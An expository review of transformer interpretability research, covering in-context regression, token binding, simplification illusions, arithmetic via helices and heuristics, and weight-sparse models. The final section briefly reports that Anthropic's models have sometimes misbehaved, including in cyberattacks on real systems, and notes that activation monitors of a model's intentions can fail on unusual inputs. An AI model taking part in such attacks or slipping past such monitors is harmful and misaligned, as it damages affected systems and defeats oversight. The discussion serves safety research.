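Linear attention can't divide 4 by 5 directly, but it can approach the answer over several layers. Starting from $x = 4$ and repeatedly replacing $x$ with $x - 0.1(5x - 4)$ gives 2.4, 1.6, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, approaching 0.8. One more layer multiplies the result by 10. The repeated step is a form of preconditioning, and the vector it produces is the preconditioned input.

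The trained weights did have a simple structure. Each head has a QK product and an OV product of 40 × 40 entries each, or 3,200 numbers. Both products consisted mainly of blocks that were close to multiples of the identity matrix, and replacing each block with its average diagonal value left 16 numbers per head. The loss again barely changed when these compressed weights were averaged with the trained ones.

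Even so, the researchers could not match the compressed formula to the method they had constructed. Reducing the weights to a short formula was evidently not enough to show what its terms do. With four heads in each of six layers, the formula still has 384 interacting numbers. Lutz and colleagues had more success with their matrix-completion networks, where a similar compression left three numbers per layer and a two-line update.

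Von Oswald and colleagues therefore used one set of probes to decode the next item from each layer's activations and another to decode the preconditioned input. Both became more accurate with depth and with longer sequences, as expected from the constructed method. The trained network's loss was also close to that of the constructed method with the same number of steps.

### Ordinary tokens and a full architecture

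The next networks received one item per token and had seven layers with softmax attention, MLPs, layer normalisation, positional encodings and embedding layers at both ends. The first layer learned to combine neighbouring items, as the ready-made tokens had done. At position 50, a linear probe on its output could recover item 49 almost perfectly, but little about earlier items. Its heads attended to the current and previous positions regardless of what those positions contained. The researchers call this token binding, and the first head in the copying circuit does the same thing.

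The number of earlier items the first layer drew on depended on the task. In one version, each item contained only five of the hidden state's 15 numbers, so a network needed at least three consecutive items to work out the state. In this version, the probes could recover the previous four items. This is good evidence that the first layer binds items because doing so helps with prediction, and not just because first layers do this whatever the task.

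Position is part of the algorithm here, since "the previous item" is defined by position, not content. The paper's list of settings shows the positional encodings attached only to the queries and keys of the first layer, while its methods section describes them as added to every input. Either way, the later layers don't need to locate neighbouring items, because the first layer has already combined them.

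From the second layer on, attention was close to linear. To test this, the researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. With large enough input vectors, the loss hardly changed, except when they replaced the first layer. Small errors might still add up if they replaced all the later layers at once.

Near-linear attention counts against a rival explanation, in which the network finds the most similar earlier item and copies what came next. That method needs a sharp softmax that puts nearly all the attention on one item. After 1, 2, 4, it predicts 4, because the earlier item most similar to 4 is 2, and 4 followed it. The two algorithms have the same first layer and differ only afterwards, so finding token binding in a network doesn't show which one it uses.

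This study restored the embedding only in a weak sense. Its embedding layer turns ten meaningful numbers into forty, whereas a language model starts with unrelated vectors for many thousands of symbols and must learn any arithmetic relation between those symbols during training. The study therefore still avoided the main difficulty of working out what the vectors represent.

### What the probes and loss curves establish

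Matching loss curves show that the network and the constructed method predict about equally well, but so would many other methods that approach the least-squares answer. The researchers tuned the constructed method for its own performance, not to imitate the network, so the match isn't an artefact of fitting. Still, it is evidence about the function the network computes more than about the algorithm it uses.

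The probes for the next item are also weak evidence, since they would succeed on any network that improves its prediction layer by layer. The preconditioned input is a more specific target. In a control where every sequence used the same $W$, the network didn't need to infer it, and the probes for the preconditioned input did worse and barely improved with depth. These probes therefore don't succeed on every network trained on such sequences. Swapping the preconditioned input between two sequences and checking the prediction would test more directly whether the network uses it.

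The most convincing evidence is a mistake that appeared when Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained networks regression problems written as $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on, a format absent from training. A network that binds every pair of neighbours will also treat $y_1 \to x_2$ as an example, although the two numbers are unrelated. With the earlier examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ and the query 3, the sequence is 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Such a network would learn from 1 → 2, 2 → 2, 2 → 3 and 3 → 3, which lowers the least-squares prediction from 4.8 to 3.5.

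The networks did show this weakness. Their loss rose briefly before it fell, as happens in some language models, and ordinary least squares trained on the same mixture of real and spurious pairs had a similar curve. Adding a trained separator token after each pair helped. These results support both binding and the fitting of a linear rule, but they don't show whether the networks use gradient descent or a faster method, because both would fit the same spurious pairs.

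The researchers also trained small language models on a large collection of English text and code. In some, a layer that solves the least-squares problem exactly replaced later softmax layers. These models essentially matched ordinary ones with two layers and came close with four. This shows that a layer designed for least squares is useful for text, but as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't establish that ordinary language models work this way.

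### Simplifying a network after training

Researchers often make a trained network easier to read by keeping only its most prominent features, for example by plotting activations along the few directions in which they vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested such simplifications by replacing a network's queries and keys with simplified versions and comparing the resulting predictions with those of the original network.

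The researchers first trained two-layer networks to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The first layer works out the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket. When the researchers reduced the second layer's queries and keys from 32 dimensions to four, the simplified model almost always made the same prediction as the original on bracket structures seen in training. On structures absent from training, the original remained nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

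The errors suggest that the simplified model lost finer information about depth. The most prominent directions encode coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even, so brackets at depths 3 and 5 look much alike. These facts are often enough for easy strings. An eight-dimensional version also failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original usually succeeded.

A simplification can also make a network look more accurate than it is. The researchers replaced the second layer's softmax with a rule that puts all the attention on the highest-scoring position. The simplified network agreed closely with the original on familiar and unfamiliar structures, but it was slightly more accurate on brackets nested more deeply than in training. The original sometimes scored the right position highest and still failed, because it spread too much attention over other positions. A researcher who studied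 only the simplified network would have expected the original to succeed in these cases.

The problem also appeared in four-layer networks trained on Java to predict the next character of code, then tested on languages including JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was worst for the behaviour that most resembles an algorithm, in which an attention head appears to copy earlier names, as in the copying circuit. When the researchers reduced this head's queries and keys to 16 dimensions, the network kept its original prediction for 75% of repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61% in the other languages. The results differed little between languages for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby characters.

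*Interpretability Illusions* simplified one component at a time in small networks, and simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger errors. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows a likely cause of such errors in an MLP trained to recognise an easy feature and a hard one. The network identified the easy feature perfectly when the researchers kept only the two most prominent directions, but it performed at chance on the hard one until they kept at least four.

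Ranking directions by how much queries and keys vary has another problem. The ranking depends partly on the arbitrary basis inside the head, so a direction can rank high without being important. For example, doubling one coordinate of every query and halving it in every key leaves all attention scores unchanged. But if queries and keys initially vary equally along that coordinate, this change more than doubles its variance in the combined set. Simplifying the QK product itself would avoid this problem.

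Researchers can still simplify models, but they need to test the simplifications more strictly. A simplified model's agreement with the original on more data of the same kind is weak evidence that the two will agree on new kinds of input. Huang and colleagues used a better test by comparing their extracted programs with the original networks on inputs up to three times as long as those in training.

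### Do language models learn in context by gradient descent?

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, and some researchers have proposed that they do this by gradient descent. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes two claims: that some set of transformer weights carries out gradient descent on a given task, and that any transformer trained on ordinary text learns in context this way, for any well-defined task. The constructions for linear regression prove versions of the first claim but don't settle the second.

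One of their weaker objections to the second claim is that the gradient-step construction of von Oswald and colleagues consists mostly of zeros. At the width of LLaMA-7B, an early language model from Meta, over 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer near-zero entries. But rotating the residual stream fills in the zeros without changing what the network computes, so dense weights are compatible with gradient descent. A better test would use a quantity that rotation doesn't change, such as the singular values of the QK product, which are all 0 or 1 in the construction.

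They also ask how a network with fixed weights could set the step size, since the construction divides by the number of examples $N$. Ordinary softmax attention may supply this division, which linear attention lacks, because for small scores $z$ it gives each of $N$ examples a weight of about $(1+z)/N$.

Their argument about example order is more serious. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the errors from all examples, so order makes no difference. Yet Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B's predictions for news classification changed when they rearranged eight examples in the prompt. This rules out an exact match with whole-batch gradient descent.

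Sensitivity to the order of examples doesn't rule out every kind of gradient descent. The construction by Akyürek and colleagues processes one example at a time, so order affects its predictions. Reversing the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ changes its prediction for the query 3 from 2.16 to 2.22. A language model's causal mask and positional encodings, which the simplest regression networks lack, could add to the effect of order.

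Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA-7B's answers when it had read examples in its prompt with its answers after ordinary training on the same examples. The two methods performed differently across datasets and numbers of examples, and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. This is good evidence that reading examples isn't equivalent to retraining the whole model, or the parts of it they tried retraining. But the regression networks fit a small temporary model to the data in the prompt, and retraining LLaMA's own weights doesn't test whether LLaMA does the same.

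Positive evidence needs controls as well. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined measures that had seemed to show that in-context learning resembles gradient descent in language models. Untrained models scored about as high, although they can't learn in context. As with random cores and unrestricted alignment maps, a method's results are poor evidence about a trained network if the method also succeeds on an untrained one.

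The question remains open, partly because it is hard to state for text. In the regression networks, $x$ and $y$ are numbers in known slots. For a news article and its label, a researcher must first decide which activations count as the input, the target and the temporary model. With enough freedom in that choice, the researcher could probably make many learning methods fit, so any test should make the choice on one set of tasks and apply it unchanged to others.

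### How language models add

Addition is a better case for comparing toy models with language models, because everyone agrees on the inputs and the answer. But the comparison depends on the tokeniser, the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its embedding table can store facts about 59 as a whole, such as its size and its last digit. A model that reads 5 and 9 as separate tokens has to combine them first.

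*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on sums of numbers small enough to be single tokens. It found that the model's activations represent numbers partly as waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Slow waves helped to determine the approximate size of the answer, and fast waves helped to determine its remainder when divided by a small number such as 2, which shows whether the answer is odd or even.

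The high-frequency waves seem to come from the embedding. A model trained on sums from scratch relied on low-frequency waves and was less accurate, but giving it token embeddings from a pretrained model fixed this. Those embeddings had evidently picked up useful information about numbers from ordinary text, before any training on addition. Jia's transplants between modular addition networks support the same conclusion, because a trained network's embedding helped the new network far more than its core alone did.

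Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a similar pattern in three models with six to eight billion parameters, for numbers from 0 to 99. They describe it as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

$$h(a) = C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\big]^\top$$

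Here $C$ is a fitted matrix that places these nine numbers in the model's activations. For 36 + 59, the parts combine as follows:

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Sum | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | Size |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is divisible by 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

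No single part has to be precise, because the last digit can correct a rough estimate of the answer's size. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this explanation by replacing activations with fitted helices, which preserved much of the model's performance.

They call the method a Clock, but they did not isolate how the MLPs turn the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. In the modular networks, that step distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. The name therefore fits the representation, but the evidence that the model uses the Clock algorithm is incomplete.

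Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They traced arithmetic in Llama 3 8B and other models to a small set of neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern, such as the answer lying in a certain range or a number having a certain remainder. Each neuron raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer ends up with the highest score. They call this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table.

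The two accounts overlap because they can describe the same neuron. For example, a neuron's input might be a wave of period 10 that peaks at answers ending in 5. The wave is 1 at its peak, 0.81 for answers ending in 4 or 6, and 0.31 for those ending in 3 or 7. If the neuron is active only when the wave is above 0.5, it looks like a rule for answers ending in 4, 5 or 6. The wave describes the neuron's input, while the rule describes its output. McCracken and colleagues had likewise explained the neurons of modular addition networks as groups of nearby numbers on a circle.

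An intervention could help to distinguish a helix from a loose collection of rules. If the model uses a helix, moving the first number's activations one step along it should raise the answer by 1 for every pair of numbers. If the model uses a loose collection of rules, the same change might raise the answer by 1 for only some pairs.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic uses attribution graphs to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, with one path for the size of the sum and another for its last digit. To make such a graph, the researchers replace the model's MLPs with a trained substitute whose features are easier to read, hold the attention patterns fixed, and trace which features affect which. Because this simplifies the model after training, the warning from *Interpretability Illusions* applies. Anthropic also intervened on the original model, which is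 a good safeguard for the inputs it tested. For this sum, the graph and the helix suggest much the same procedure, since the helix's line provides the size and its circle with period 10 provides the last digit.

All four accounts depend on each number fitting into one token. When the answer is also a single token, the model produces all of its digits at once and never has to pass a carry from one output to the next. A model that writes digit by digit from the left must output the 9 of 95 before the 5, so it has to compute the carry from 6 + 9 before it writes either digit.

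Longer numbers raise the alignment problem again. Llama 3.1 splits them into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234 + 567 becomes 123, 4, +, 567. In this sum, 123 stands for 1,230 and 567 stands for itself. A helix for single tokens doesn't explain how the model matches the place values, which was the difficult part for the small networks that Cho and colleagues trained on long sums.

### Training a language model to be readable

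Another approach is to build a language model that is easier to interpret from the start. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with most of their weights forced to be exactly zero. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss on the training text. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the network badly damaged performance, so the tasks depended on these circuits.

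Training a network to have very few nonzero weights also largely fixes its basis, because rotating the residual stream or the queries and keys would generally replace zeros with nonzero weights. Reordering or rescaling the coordinates is still possible, but neither makes the network harder to read. A single entry of $W_K$ may well have a stable meaning in such a network.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights can be interpreted in four models: a sparse model of computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had explanations that passed the paper's checks, but this was not true of the dense models. So single weights are hard to interpret at least partly because of how we normally train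 transformers.

A sparse model may learn a different algorithm from a dense one, just as a Discrete Transformer without MLPs found the larger of two numbers by another method. OpenAI therefore trains the sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations at each layer. During training, a mixed network that switches between sparse and dense layers must still predict text well. If this works, a researcher could find a feature in the sparse model and use a bridge to locate its counterpart in the dense one.

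The bridges are linear, so they can't act as look-up tables as unrestricted alignment maps can. Successful bridges would show that the two models have similar information at the same depth, in forms that a linear map can convert, but a layer in each model may still compute the next state differently. For example, the Clock and Pizza algorithms could start with the same circles and end with the same answer, and a bridge at each end would not distinguish them. To detect such differences, researchers would also need to intervene within the layer and use inputs unlike the training text.

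### Ordinary neurons and new priorities

Researchers at the company Goodfire argue that ordinary language models are more readable than most of the field had assumed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Neurons are a sensible place to look because an MLP's nonlinear function makes them better defined than coordinates of the residual stream. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, their colleague Cammarata goes further, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

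Cammarata's argument starts with InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, and many researchers blamed superposition, the packing of many features into few dimensions. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. If that result extends to language models, some of the difficulty in interpreting them comes from particular design choices rather than a general need for superposition.

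The step from neurons to algorithms warrants caution. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply by testingthewaters (2026), cites Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increases a model's loss by only 2.9%. But this figure is an average, and *Interpretability Illusions* found that simplified networks can match the original on familiar data and still fail on harder or less familiar inputs. The reply also notes that nobody outside the leading labs can check whether the methods work on models with unpublished architectures. The frequency-ranking programs of Lee and colleagues also showed that knowing what every variable means may not be enough to recover the algorithm.

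The largest interpretability teams have moved away from complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes Google DeepMind's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed mainly to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

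Part of the reason is urgency. Lindsey writes that newer models solve more problems without putting their reasoning into words, so reading what they write may reveal less about what they are doing. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy techniques for monitoring a model's activations directly. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have sometimes misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real systems. Such an investigation may need to establish only what a model had represented at a particular moment, or which part of its instructions led to an action. That is a much smaller task than recovering an algorithm and doesn't require a full account of every layer.

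It still requires interpreting the vectors. A tool that reads a model's intentions from its activations is a kind of alignment map, and it can fail on inputs unlike those used to build it. This is a serious limitation for monitoring, because the cases that matter most are likely to be unusual.
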